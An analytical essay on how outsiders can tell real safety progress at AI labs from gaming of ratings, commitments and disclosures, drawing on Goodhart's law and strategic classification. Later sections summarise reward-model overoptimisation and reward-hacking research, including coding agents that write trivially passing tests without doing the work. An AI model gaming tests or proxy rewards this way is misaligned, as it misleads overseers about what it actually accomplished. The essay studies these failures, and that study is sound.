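# Telling Genuine Safety Improvement from Indicator Gaming at AI Labs

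## What outsiders measure at AI labs, and what counts as gaming

AI labs are the companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, that train the most capable AI models. A lab's safety, meaning how well it keeps its models from causing serious harm, matters to many people who don't work there, but almost none of them can go in and look. They rely on published policies, promises, test results and grades from expert panels. When one of these improves, the lab may have become safer, or it may have learned what outsiders look at and improved only that.

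Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, a proposal for outside audits of labs, accept that many safety details are legitimately confidential and take an expert to interpret. But they note that what labs do publish rarely includes the exact conditions of a test, or whether anyone softened or withheld a bad result. Labs mostly test their own models and decide what to release, which the paper compares to companies "grading their own homework". Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey of the field, found that leading labs are disclosing less and that independent tests don't always confirm what developers report.

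When outsiders can't measure something directly, they measure something related. For example, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, would like to know what labs spend on protecting model weights, the files of numbers that make up a trained model. Labs rarely disclose this, so the institute's report card for labs, the *AI Safety Index* (2026), looks instead at how they assess the cybersecurity risks of their models. The two are related, but a lab could do well at one and badly at the other.

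### Ratings, commitments and disclosures

An *external metric* is a sign, or set of signs, that people outside a lab use to judge it. Most are ratings, commitments or disclosures.

To rate AI labs, an outside body gathers evidence about several of them and turns it into scores. In the AI Safety Index, seven experts gave nine companies letter grades across 37 indicators, and the best overall grade in July 2026 was Anthropic's C+. The institute that publishes the index set no fixed weights for indicators within a subject area and keeps each expert's grades confidential, so outsiders can't work out how much one new policy changed a grade. The institute also concedes that it has to assume the companies' official reports are truthful.

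A commitment is a public promise about conduct. The UK government announced in *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) that sixteen AI companies had promised to "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep its risks below set thresholds. In the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), the signatories also promised to publish a safety framework. Anyone can check whether a framework exists, but the promise to hold back a model is much harder to check because it applies only when a risk passes a threshold, and the lab usually measures the risk itself.

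Disclosures are reports by a lab about its own models or practices. The standard one is the system card, a safety report released with a new model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 covers tests of whether the model could help someone make a chemical or biological weapon, how well it hacks, and how it answers harmful requests. Opus 5.5 did worse than the previous model, Claude Opus 5, on some of these tests. For example, it handled requests about tracking people and running influence operations less safely in long conversations. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has sections on much the same dangers, plus one on the company's internal use of the model.

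### Improvement, gaming and the target

The *target quality* is what an outsider cares about but cannot observe directly, such as how well a lab prevents serious harm. An *indicator* is an observable stand-in for it, such as a policy, a grade, or a test score.

A *genuine improvement* is a change at the lab that raises the target quality, whatever the lab's motive and whether or not the indicator prompted it. If a lab hires safety investigators purely to get a better grade, and they then catch a dangerous flaw, the lab has improved. A change required by law can also be a genuine improvement. California's SB 53 requires the developers it covers to give staff an anonymous internal channel for reporting catastrophic risks, and a channel that works is an improvement even if the lab set it up reluctantly.

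*Gaming* is an action that a lab takes to raise an indicator and that does not raise the target quality. *Ineffective effort* also raises only the indicator, but the lab meant to raise the target. Neither makes the lab safer, but the motive matters because it affects what the lab does next. A lab that meant to raise the target will want to know that the measure failed and will probably fix it, while a lab that only wanted a higher indicator has little reason to.

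*Score inflation* is the part of a rise in an indicator that doesn't reflect a rise in the target quality, whatever the reason. Suppose a panel raises a lab's score from 1.3 to 2.3 on a four-point scale, but a rater who could see everything inside the lab would have raised it by only 0.4. The other 0.6 is score inflation. In practice no such rater exists, so nobody can calculate score inflation directly. Use of the term doesn't accuse a lab of gaming, because scores can also be inflated by sincere efforts that fail, luck, a change of panel, or Goodhart's law, the tendency of an indicator to lose its link with the target quality once people act on it.

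All of these terms depend on the outsider's target. For example, OpenAI's staff have had an anonymous line for raising concerns since April 2024, as the company said when it published a revised Raising Concerns Policy (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI first published such a policy in October 2024, according to *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) by the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that supports people who report dangers from inside AI companies. The line therefore ran for about six months before outsiders could read the policy. An outsider measuring transparency should count the publication as an improvement, but one measuring safety should give no credit for the line at that point, because it was already running.

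Publication may still help safety later. AIWI argues that outsiders can only criticise a policy they can read, and that criticism can lead to a better one. The safety gain then comes when the policy improves. AIWI rates only transparency, not safety, and warns that a published policy might still be ineffective. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, a Stanford scorecard, also measures transparency, so a lab fairly earns points on it for writing up an old practice.

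The same news can be good or bad depending on what outsiders are trying to measure. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, the company raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (models acting on aims their developers did not intend) from "very low" to "low". This is encouraging as a sign of candour but discouraging as a sign of safety. Some disputes over ratings are also about what to measure. When the French lab Mistral came last in the AI Safety Index, it told Axios (*AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, 2026) that the approach penalises open models like its own, where the customer decides which safety controls to build in. Mistral disagrees with the index about what a safe lab looks like, but it was not accusing anyone of gaming.

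### One policy, four histories

In an invented example, an expert panel gives a lab a D+ for governance in spring. In summer the lab publishes a whistleblower policy that lets staff report dangers anonymously, forbids punishing them for it, and requires an investigator to answer within ninety days. In autumn the panel raises the grade to a C+. This could have come about in at least four different ways.

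The policy changed how engineers report dangerous releases. Before it, an engineer who thought a release was dangerous could tell her manager, who was often the person pushing for the release. Now she writes to an investigator who answers to the board. In August, one such report delays a release for two weeks while the team reruns a botched test.

*The policy described an old practice.* The lab had run this exact system for three years without telling anyone outside. Nothing inside the lab changed, so as far as safety goes, the whole rise is score inflation. Yet the new grade is more accurate than the old one, because the panel had been underrating the lab. This can happen under the Future of Life Institute's scoring of whistleblowing policies, which rates 29 items from 0 to 10 and gives a 0 wherever the institute finds no information. A good practice that nobody has disclosed therefore scores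 the same as no practice.

A lab's management may adopt a whistleblowing policy sincerely and still find that nobody uses it, because staff don't trust the reporting channel. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* explains why that could happen at OpenAI. The company can dismiss most of its staff at will, they could lose large future payouts, and the reporting channels run through the legal team that would have to defend the company. AIWI adds that in 95% of the retaliation cases documented by the US Securities and Exchange Commission, the victim had first reported internally. That figure would make an engineer hesitate, although it is less alarming than it sounds, since about 75% of the commission's successful cases in 2021 also began with an internal report.

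*The lab wrote the policy for the raters.* Someone went through the panel's criteria, drafted a paragraph for each, and published the result within a month, but the lab hired no investigator and briefed no managers. The criteria would have been easy to find. On its web page for the Index, the Future of Life Institute lists ways for each company to improve its future scores "with relatively modest effort", and it advises all three Chinese companies to establish and publicise a whistleblower policy. That's sensible advice, but a lab could publicise a policy while doing little to put it into practice.

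| History | If the target is safety | If the target is transparency |
|---|---|---|
| Policy changed practice | Genuine improvement | Genuine improvement |
| Policy described an old practice | No change; gaming if the lab published it for the grade | Genuine improvement |
| Sincere policy, no users | Ineffective effort | Genuine improvement |
| Policy written for the raters | Gaming | No improvement, and worse if readers now believe in an investigator who doesn't exist |

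The text of the policy could be the same in all four histories, so reading it more closely won't show which one happened. An outsider would first need dates. If the reporting line received its first report three years before the policy appeared, the practice is older than the policy.

AIWI also wants companies to track how many reports they receive, how many people choose to stay anonymous, how often retaliation follows and how satisfied the reporters are. The number of reports is hard to interpret by itself, because zero could mean that there was nothing to report, that staff were afraid, or that they had never heard of the reporting line. A staff survey would help narrow down the explanation. The Future of Life Institute's benchmark for such a survey is that at least 70% of staff agree that they can raise safety concerns without fear. Outsiders would also need case files to see whether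 any report changed a decision.

Even with all that, a sincere policy that nobody has used could look the same as one written for the raters. Telling them apart requires evidence of intent, such as early drafts, a budget for investigators, or an executive's message, sent months after the grade came out, asking why nobody was using the hotline.

Outsiders have very little information about how well labs' reporting systems work. In the 2026 Index, all nine companies scored zero for regularly measuring this. Given how the institute scores missing information, a zero means only that it found no evidence of such measurement, and labs may well keep figures they don't share. AIWI reports that Anthropic informally shared some information about the use of its system in a review with METR, an outside evaluator, and that Anthropic's policy promises monitoring and reviews.

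Disputes occasionally show outsiders some of what a lab does in practice. The Index's reviewers thought Meta's whistleblowing policy was reasonable as written, but marked the company down for actively enforcing an agreement that bars a former director from disparaging Meta.

The circumstances in which a lab published its whistleblowing policy bear on why it published, but have little bearing on whether the reporting line works, since a lab may run its line well or neglect it whether it published voluntarily or under pressure. In mid-2025, OpenAI was the only company with a full public policy, and the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) pointed out that OpenAI had published only after the press exposed its restrictive non-disparagement clauses. AIWI credits Anthropic with being the first to publish without pressure from a regulator or a scandal, though AIWI itself had been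 campaigning for publication for months. The Information reported that one company responded to that campaign with a cease-and-desist letter.

### Who acts on the metrics, and what mistakes cost

Many people have to make decisions before better evidence is available. Legislators use these signs to judge whether voluntary measures are enough. Ben Garfinkel, who directs the Centre for the Governance of AI, expected the 2024 commitments to support informed policymaking and help the public judge whether companies were doing enough. Journalists report the grades, as Axios did when Meta rose from sixth place to fourth. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) advised business customers to ask suppliers for current test results and an explanation of any change to their safety commitments, and warned that the grades do not certify how safely a model performs in use. Brundage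 and colleagues add investors and insurers to these groups, and some insurers refuse to cover AI-related harms at all because they can't estimate the risk.

Staff may influence labs most directly. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, says that many people joined Anthropic, the company he runs, because of some responsible practice it was known for. He asks them to tell that to the companies they turned down, and reports that those companies then "become much more interested" in the practice. He has an obvious stake in this story, but the mechanism is plausible. It works just as well for a practice that only looks responsible. Labs also pay attention to ratings. Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, told Axios that its survey was already affecting internal discussions.

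Outsiders can mistakenly reward a lab for a show of safety. The lab then gets the contract or the recruit, and a legislator may not write a needed rule. This also hurts other labs. Brundage and colleagues describe the problem as adverse selection, in which careful developers bear higher costs while less careful ones make similar claims for less money. If buyers can't tell the claims apart, the careful developers are at a competitive disadvantage.

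The opposite mistake is to dismiss real work as a show, which is easy to do because suspicion takes little effort and is often justified. In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of leading labs signed a statement asking the US government to help slow AI development if needed. The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) recounted how critics quickly called it virtue signalling or an attempt to capture the regulators. By September Fortune (2026) described Anthropic and OpenAI as apparently competing to show more concern for safety. Such a competition could produce real precautions or only statements. If outsiders dismiss both, a lab gains nothing from the precautions, which cost more. Amodei's mechanism also stops working, because it depends on job candidates believing that the practice is real.

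How sure an outsider should be before giving credit depends on which mistake would do more harm. Let *p* be the probability that an improvement is genuine, *S* the loss from rewarding an improvement made only for show, and *D* the loss from dismissing real work. Giving credit has the lower expected loss when (1 − *p*)*S* < *pD*, or equivalently when *p* > *S*/(*S* + *D*). That threshold is 50% if the two losses are equal and 75% if rewarding a show is three times as bad. The losses differ from person to person, so a journalist and a government buyer could look at the invented lab's C+, agree on the odds, and still reasonably treat it differently. The engineer deciding whether to use the new reporting line has the most to lose from trusting a show, because she could lose her job.

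## Four ways an indicator and safety come apart

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, writing about British monetary policy, observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone tries to use it to control something. Most people know Goodhart's law in the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's words: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Neither wording explains why the measure fails. The blog post *Goodhart Taxonomy* (Garrabrant, 2017) proposed at least four mechanisms, and *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) described them more formally.

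Garrabrant illustrates all four with basketball. Height helps, but the tallest player in a group usually isn't the best (*regressional*). Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record at 8′11″, needed leg braces to walk and would have struggled to play at all (*extremal*). Someone who takes up basketball to get taller won't grow taller by playing (*causal*). Aspiring professionals may lie about their height (*adversarial*).

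In the 2018 paper, a "regulator" is anyone who uses a measure to choose or steer. The regulator has a goal G, can see only a measure M, and accepts whatever scores above some threshold. When outsiders judge AI labs, G is safety and M might be a rating. The regulator could be a legislator, or an engineer who applies only to labs rated C or better.

### Regressional: selecting for noise

Every score contains some error. A reviewer may be in a generous mood, or the researchers may have missed a document. Write M = G + N, where N is noise unrelated to safety, and measure M and G from their averages across labs. If G and N both follow normal distributions, the safety to expect from a lab with score m is m times a constant. That constant is the covariance of G and M divided by the variance of M. Since N is unrelated to G, the covariance is just Var(G), and the variance of M is Var(G) + Var(N).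 So:

E[G | M = m] = m · Var(G) / (Var(G) + Var(N))

If safety and noise vary equally, the fraction is one half, so a lab that scores 2 points above average is expected to be only 1 point above average in safety, with the other point due to noise.

A rise in a score usually deserves even more scepticism than a high score, because a rise is the difference between two ratings, each with its own noise. Suppose Var(G) and Var(N) are both 1, and labs' true changes in safety over six months have a variance of 0.25. The fraction for a rise is then 0.25 / (0.25 + 2), or one ninth. If a lab's score rose by a point more than average, the best guess is that its safety improved by about 0.11 more than average.

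To use the formula, outsiders need to know how noisy a rating is. In the AI Safety Index, not every reviewer graded every subject area, and the Future of Life Institute averaged the grades it had. If two reviewers make independent errors of similar size, the correlation between their grades across labs equals the fraction in the formula, and one can use it to calculate the smaller noise in an average of several reviewers' grades. Outsiders can't do this because the individual grades are confidential. Even with the grades, the estimate might understate the noise, because all the reviewers worked from the same evidence sheets, and a mistake in a sheet could shift all their grades in the same direction without causing any disagreement.

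Comparing different ratings is harder still, because they may not measure the same thing. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored the documents in which twelve companies explain how they will manage catastrophic risks. It gave Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%, while AI Lab Watch, another scorecard, gave Meta 5% and Google DeepMind 20%. The paper attributes the difference to its focus on the text of the frameworks, whereas other scorecards also count things like safety research.

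Regressional Goodhart shows up when someone rates the labs again. The top scorers tend to fall and the bottom scorers tend to rise, even if no lab has changed. Garrabrant advises still choosing the highest scorer, which remains the best bet, but estimating its true quality from a second measure with independent errors. An *audit measure* is a second measure of the same target quality that carries no reward, so labs have no reason to work on it.

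### Extremal: leaving the familiar range

An indicator may track safety well across its usual range and fail at its highest values. Manheim and Garrabrant give two reasons. The outsider's simple rule, learned from ordinary cases, may leave out something that matters only in extreme ones. Or the world may work differently at the extremes. For example, an instrument may read too low in winds stronger than its makers designed it for.

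An indicator that tracks safety at the scores seen so far may not track it at higher scores. Stelling and colleagues scored AI companies' safety frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The best framework, Anthropic's, scored 34%, and the median was 18%. A company that copied the best practice on every criterion would score 54%. Stelling and colleagues suggest that closing the gap between 18% and 54% could make labs substantially safer, provided that better frameworks go with lower risk. That's reasonable, but nobody has observed a lab at 54%, let alone 90%. A framework might reach 90% by becoming so long that staff stop consulting it. A model's refusal rate can also rise too far, if the model starts refusing harmless requests.

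If extremal Goodhart is present, a graph of the indicator against an audit measure climbs and then flattens or turns down. With only a dozen labs, the evidence for that bend may be one or two points. Garrabrant's remedy is to prefer options that score high, but not so high that they fall outside the range in which the score was observed to track the goal. A rater could similarly give no extra credit above a certain score, or recheck whether the indicator still tracks safety whenever a lab sets a new high score.

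### Causal: acting on a mere correlate

Well-run labs tend to be safer and to publish safety policies, because good management leads to both. A legislator who makes publication compulsory changes why labs publish but not how they are managed, so the law may not make them safer. Garrabrant (2017) defined this as causal Goodhart, in which someone sees a correlation and acts on the indicator but fails to move the goal. The problem doesn't arise for an engineer who only uses the policies to choose an employer, because that choice doesn't affect why the labs wrote them.

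A detailed safety framework used to suggest that a lab was careful, but now it may only suggest that the lab faced a compliance deadline. The Future of Life Institute found that five companies, including Anthropic and xAI, published fuller frameworks as US and EU deadlines approached, but that the frameworks had "weak teeth". Some lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits or a clear decision-maker. Stelling and colleagues' scores can't distinguish careful labs from those just meeting a deadline, because they reflect whether a framework describes a process, not whether the process is any good. A lab could earn credit for defining a danger threshold even if it set the threshold too high to catch anything.

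However, a law can also create a causal link between an indicator and safety. California's SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own framework, which gives developers some reason to keep their published promises, but also a reason to promise less.

Manheim and Garrabrant instead define the causal variant as one in which the regulator's own action breaks the link between the measure and the goal, even if the regulator has misunderstood nothing. For example, someone who knows exactly how wind speed varies across a site may build many windmills there and find that they have slowed the wind. The regulator might act on the measure itself, on a step between the goal and the measure, or on a cause that the two share.

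Changing a shared cause of an indicator and safety can break the link between them while making every lab safer. Suppose good labs publish good policies because they have competent safety teams, and a new law makes every lab hire such a team. All the labs improve, but outsiders can no longer use the policies to tell them apart, since the remaining differences are mostly accidental. This counts as causal Goodhart under the 2018 definition but not under the 2017 one. The 2017 definition is more useful for judging whether a lab has improved, because it describes an indicator that rises when safety does not.

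When an indicator is correlated with safety but doesn't cause it, the correlation can depend on why labs published. A better policy goes with a better audit result among labs that published voluntarily, but not among those required to publish. The remedy is to check that the indicator causes safety before requiring it, or to require something that does, such as a working investigator rather than a page describing one.

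### Adversarial: a lab with other goals

Labs also want revenue, recruits and the freedom to release models, so they have reason to influence any indicator that affects these. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish two situations. In the first, an agent knows how the regulator will choose and arranges things accordingly. In the second, the regulator offers a reward and the agent earns it in a way that defeats its purpose. They call the second a cobra effect, after a possibly untrue story that British authorities in India paid for dead cobras and people began breeding them.

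Labs' accounts of their own commitments may be an example. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) traced 710 commitments across twelve revisions of labs' safety frameworks and compared the changes with what the labs had announced. Three quarters of the changes to existing commitments weakened or removed them. The labs' accounts failed to identify 64% of all material changes by a strict standard, and 30% by a lenient one that accepts a vague mention. By the strict standard, they missed 70% of weakenings but only 52% of strengthenings, so a reader who relied on them would underestimate how much the commitments had weakened.

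Zhu considers the innocent explanation that the people who write a changelog list the changes they meant to make and overlook the others. That would explain why there are gaps, but not why the gaps favoured the lab in seven of the eight revisions Zhu could compare. A tendency to display one thing and do another would explain both. This is decent evidence that the accounts are skewed, but weaker evidence of intent, since staff may just prefer writing about improvements. The coding also relied heavily on an AI model, and Zhu was the only person who checked it.

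Adversarial Goodhart generally produces errors that favor the lab and gains that appear only where raters look. Garrabrant suggests keeping the measure secret, but admits that nobody understands this variant well. Secrecy also means that a lab that sincerely wants to improve can't learn from the criteria. Another approach is to give the lab less choice about what it shows. Anthropic now publishes a redline, a marked-up copy showing every edit, when it revises its main safety policy. Zhu checked one redline in full and found that it marked all five material changes. By the strict standard, Anthropic's changelog and version notes alone would have missed two of them.

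### A gap does not prove gaming

The first three variants can inflate a score without anyone gaming it. For example, the invented lab's governance grade rose from D+ to C+ after it published a whistleblower policy. A generous reviewer may have joined the panel. The policy may have been more detailed than any before it, beyond the point where more detail is associated with more safety. Or a new law may have required the policy. In each case, the grade rose more than safety did, though nobody at the lab was trying to fool anyone. Showing that a rise overstates a lab's progress therefore doesn't prove gaming.

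Finding noise in an indicator does not rule out gaming. Manheim and Garrabrant point out that an adversarial agent works through the other mechanisms, for instance by making the noise worse or pushing the measure to an extreme. A lab that exploits a lenient reviewer may look just like a lab that got one by luck. Repeated ratings can help tell them apart, because luck averages out, while a lab that keeps exploiting the same weakness keeps its inflated score.

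Some writers use "Goodhart's law" only for the adversarial variant. The glossary in Brundage and colleagues' auditing proposal, for example, defines it as actors optimising for compliance targets instead of the outcomes behind them. A reader who knows the term from that definition will assume that somebody optimised for the target when they learn that Goodhart's law inflated a score.

### When pushing a measure does harm

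Pursuing an inflated score may still be worthwhile if safety rises too, even if more slowly. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) examines when this stops being true. As in the regressional model, the measure M equals the goal G plus an independent error, but the error need not be normal. The paper calls Goodhart's law *weak* when raising the measure further does nothing for the goal, and *strong* when it harms the goal. Which one occurs depends on the tail of the error distribution, or how often very large errors occur.

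Suppose an outsider considers only labs that score above a high bar. A less safe lab needs a larger lucky error to clear the bar, so whether safer labs still score higher within this group depends on how far past the bar such errors tend to carry a lab. If errors are normally distributed, very large ones are so rare that a lab needing one usually only just clears the bar, and safer labs therefore still score higher on average. With exponential errors, which have a somewhat heavier tail, the average overshoot is the same however far the lab had to go. If safety also has an upper limit, scores above a high enough bar then carry no information about safety, which is the weak form.

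Power-law errors have a much heavier tail, and the overshoot grows with the distance. If the density of the errors falls off as x^(−β), a lab with safety g that clears a high bar m has an average score of

m + (m − g) / (β − 2)

With β = 4 and a bar of 3, labs that clear the bar average a score of 4 if their safety is 1 and 4.5 if it is 0, so a higher score among them indicates lower safety. When safety is bounded or has a much thinner tail than the error, raising the bar at first selects safer labs on average, but their expected safety eventually falls back to the average for all labs. If safety has the heavier tail, the highest scores identify safe labs very well.

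El-Mhamdi and Hoang calculate that when errors follow a power law, a measure with a 0.9 correlation to the goal can mislead anyone who selects less than about the top half. Selecting the top 1% safely would require a correlation of 0.99995. By their formula, picking the best of nine labs would require a correlation above 0.99, but the result applies to large populations and is only a rough guide for so few.

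It's unclear whether ratings of labs have such long-tailed errors. The AI Safety Index's grades stop at 4.3, so no lab can receive an enormous score by luck, but the harm a lab might do has no such limit. A lab with a respectable C+ could have a hidden flaw that leads to a disaster, and its grade would then greatly overstate its safety. El-Mhamdi and Hoang note that a measure without a long tail can still have a long-tailed error if the goal has a long tail. They call this reasoning speculative because the error would then depend on the goal, and their main theorems assume that it doesn't.

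Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, dropped that assumption. Let *a* be the variance of the goal, *b* the variance of the error and *c* their covariance. If the goal and error are normally distributed, the expected goal at high scores is about (*a* + *c*) / (*a* + *b* + 2*c*) times the score. When *c* = 0, this reduces to the regressional formula. Majka and El-Mhamdi studied cases where the goal varies more than the error. In these cases, the goal keeps rising even as its correlation with the measure fades, which they call *benign*.

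The same formula gives a worse result when errors are large and favour the least safe labs, as they might if those labs work hardest on appearances. With *a* = 1, *b* = 4 and *c* = −1.5, the multiplier is −0.25, so a lab that scores 2 points above average is expected to be half a point below average in safety. This can happen without a heavy tail. Majka and El-Mhamdi also found a case with dependent errors in which a lighter tail makes the goal fall faster, so the rule about tails is reliable only for independent errors.

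### An experiment with a "gold" score

Outsiders can't see a lab's safety, so they can't observe when its score stops tracking that safety. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) at OpenAI built a setting where they could observe both a measure and the goal it stands for. AI companies often train language models with a reward model, which predicts which of two answers a person would prefer. The prediction is the measure, and people's actual preferences are the goal. Collecting enough human judgments to track the goal was too expensive, so the researchers used a large "gold" reward model in place of people. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models on its choices, then pushed the proxy score up and measured how the gold score changed.

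They pushed in two ways. In best-of-*n* sampling, a language model writes *n* answers and the researchers keep the one with the highest proxy score. In reinforcement learning, they train the language model itself to score higher. Either way the answers drift from what the original model would have written. Gao and colleagues measured the drift as *d*, the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The gold score rose, peaked and then fell, and these curves fitted it well:

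Best-of-*n*: R = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

R is the gain in the gold score, and α and β are constants that depend on the proxy. The best-of-*n* curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and falls back to zero at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose this curve using data up to *n* = 1,000, then tested it successfully up to *n* = 60,000. Larger proxies, and proxies trained on more comparisons, gave better gold scores.

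They also related the curves to the four variants. Regressional Goodhart would make the gold score rise more slowly than the proxy score, and they used α to measure the shortfall. But under the normal-noise formula the gold score should never fall, so they attributed its decline mostly to extremal Goodhart. For example, if longer answers were always better in the proxy's training data, the proxy would keep rewarding length even after longer answers stopped being better. They expected causal Goodhart to look much like the regressional kind. They thought adversarial Goodhart was probably absent because their models were too weak to manipulate the proxy.

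The experiment is useful for judging labs because best-of-*n* sampling doesn't train the language model or give it any reason to cheat. It only picks among answers the model would have written anyway, yet the proxy score still outpaced the gold score. The parallel with labs is loose, though, because no lab can try 60,000 policies on a rating panel, and the gold model was itself only a substitute for human judgment.

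The same problem persists under direct preference optimisation, a newer method that needs no separate reward model, according to the 2026 survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved that when the proxy's errors are heavy-tailed, a model can earn an arbitrarily high proxy score while doing no better on the real goal than before training, even with a penalty for drifting from the original model. However, the reward models they tested seemed to have light tails.

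Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the experiment with a much larger gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons. The achievable gain grew with the square root of either the permitted KL divergence or the logarithm of the number of comparisons, whichever was smaller. Protection against over-optimisation therefore improves very slowly with more data. When data is the limit, doubling the gain achieved with 1,000 comparisons would take about a trillion. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, proved that under certain conditions a highly capable AI pursuing a fixed, flawed objective leads to catastrophe, while one with suitably limited capabilities produces valuable results.

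### Objections to the four variants

*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"*, a blog post replying to Garrabrant, objects that the regressional variant isn't Goodhart's law, because the noise is there before anyone uses the measure. If taller players are better on average, that stays true however eagerly scouts recruit for height, so height remains as good a measure as before. The post suggests reserving the name for failures beyond this unavoidable error.

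One reply is that noise does make a measure less useful among the top-scoring labs. If safety and noise have equal variances, score and safety have a correlation of 0.71 across all labs but only 0.38 within the top tenth. Each extra point of score still predicts half a point of safety, but the score is much worse at ranking the leaders. The post acknowledges this effect but doubts that Garrabrant had it in mind. The objection is right about the history. Manheim and Garrabrant concede that their categories "do not match what was originally discussed", and Garrabrant considers the adversarial variant the main mechanism behind the original law. Still, anyone explaining an inflated score has to consider noise, whatever they call it.

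The post also objects that "adversarial" is too broad. Its author came to accept the category but would like to divide it, for example by separating badly shaped incentives from corrupted information. At Fannie Mae, the US mortgage company, bonuses for higher reported earnings encouraged executives to inflate them. Manheim replied in the comments that the 2018 paper had already described the adversarial variant as the least clear. He added that failures involving several agents are really single-agent failures caused by conflicting goals or poor coordination.

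That reply helps explain how a measure fails, but an outsider needs finer distinctions. A lab that falsifies a test result and a lab that runs only tests that make it look good are both adversarial cases. Internal records could expose the falsified result, but everything the other lab published may be true.

The labels can also mislead because people use them loosely. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026), a paper about AI agents that write software, illustrates two different labels with nearly the same behaviour. Its example of extremal Goodhart is trivial tests that always pass, and its example of causal Goodhart is an AI that writes passing tests without doing the work that normally makes code correct.

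Even a correct label of a lab's motive isn't enough to tell whether the lab was gaming, because that also depends on what its actions cause. A lab that cares only about its grade may still raise it by becoming safer.

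## Defining gaming by cause and effect

Lenders, universities and employers score people, and people adapt to the scores. Computer scientists study this under the name *strategic classification*. In the standard model, which Moritz Hardt and colleagues published in 2016, an evaluator announces a scoring rule, and each person changes the features the rule uses if the better result is worth the effort or expense. *Causal Strategic Classification* (Horowitz and Rosenfeld, 2023) points out that all adaptation counts as gaming in this model, because nothing people change can affect the outcome the evaluator cares about. The model therefore doesn't distinguish a borrower who finds a better-paid job before applying for a loan from one who opens extra credit lines to raise a credit score. Later researchers dropped that assumption, and many of them use causal graphs to tell the two borrowers apart.

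### Which way the arrow points

A causal graph is a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its direct effects. *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (Miller, Milli and Hardt, 2020) uses the example of a software company that favours job applicants who contribute to open-source projects. Suppose contributors tend to be better engineers. If this is because contributing builds skill, an arrow runs from contributions to skill. If it is because skilled engineers are more inclined to contribute, the arrow runs the other way. The company's past data could look the same in both cases. But applicants who start contributing to get hired become better engineers only if contributing builds skill.

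Miller and colleagues define gaming accordingly. People improve when they change something that causes the target, and they game when they raise their score by changing something that doesn't. To classify a whole scoring rule *f*, they compare the target *Y* after people have responded to the rule with what it would have been otherwise:

I(f) = E[Y after people respond to f] − E[Y]

E stands for the average over everyone scored. If I(f) is positive, the rule encourages improvement; otherwise, it encourages gaming. Because I(f) is an average, a rating would still count as encouraging improvement if one lab became much safer in response while eight others only improved their paperwork. Miller and colleagues therefore also give a version for individuals.

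Judging a rule's effect means comparing the outcome with what would have happened without the rule, not with what happened before it. A lab that becomes safer in the year after a bad grade might have done so anyway because of a new law. In the hypothetical lab with the whistleblower policy, the investigator affects safety, but the paragraph describing her does not.

An indicator that is only a result of the target can still encourage improvement if improving is an easy enough way to raise it, so raters can't simply drop every indicator that doesn't cause safety. *Discovering Optimal Scoring Mechanisms in Causal Strategic Prediction* (Yan, Gupta and Lipton, 2023) gives the example of PhD admissions. Recommendation letters don't make anyone a better researcher, but a student who wants good letters has a reason to do good research.

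Suppose, in their simplest model, that raising a cause by 1 raises the target by 1, and each point of the target raises the score by 2. People can also fake the score directly. Each person has a budget of 5, and changing either the cause or the score uses up the square of the change. Someone who wants the highest score will raise the cause by 2 and fake 1 point. The target then rises by 2, so 4 of the 5 points gained are genuine.

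Tests of AI models often encourage real safety work even though giving fewer dangerous answers on a test doesn't cause a model to be safe. A lab that is scored on the test has reason to do that work as long as it costs less than training the model on the test questions. The remedy for causal Goodhart, checking that an indicator causes safety before requiring it, is therefore a little too strict, because what matters is how labs will raise the indicator.

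### What the designer of a rating has to know

Miller and colleagues proved that any reliable method of designing rules that encourage improvement would also reveal which variables cause which. Suppose a program takes data on how variables go together and how hard each one is to change, then either returns a rule that makes people improve or reports that no such rule exists. Someone who knows that contributions and skill are linked, but not which causes the other, could tell the program that skill is the target and that contributions are the only thing people can change directly. If the program finds a rule, contributions must cause skill, and if it reports that none exists, skill must cause contributions. Repeating this for every pair of linked variables gives the direction of every arrow in the causal graph.

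Observational data generally can't determine the direction of the causal arrows, so no program could do this from such data alone. The proof assumes that changing a cause can always raise the average value of its effect. This assumption fails if, for example, the cause only makes the effect more variable.

Good incentives are still possible under the theorem. Experiments can reveal causes, and a designer may pick a good rule through luck or common sense. But common sense is not always reliable here. Miller and colleagues mention employers who rewarded punctuality, which seems likely to raise productivity, but the evidence suggests it doesn't.

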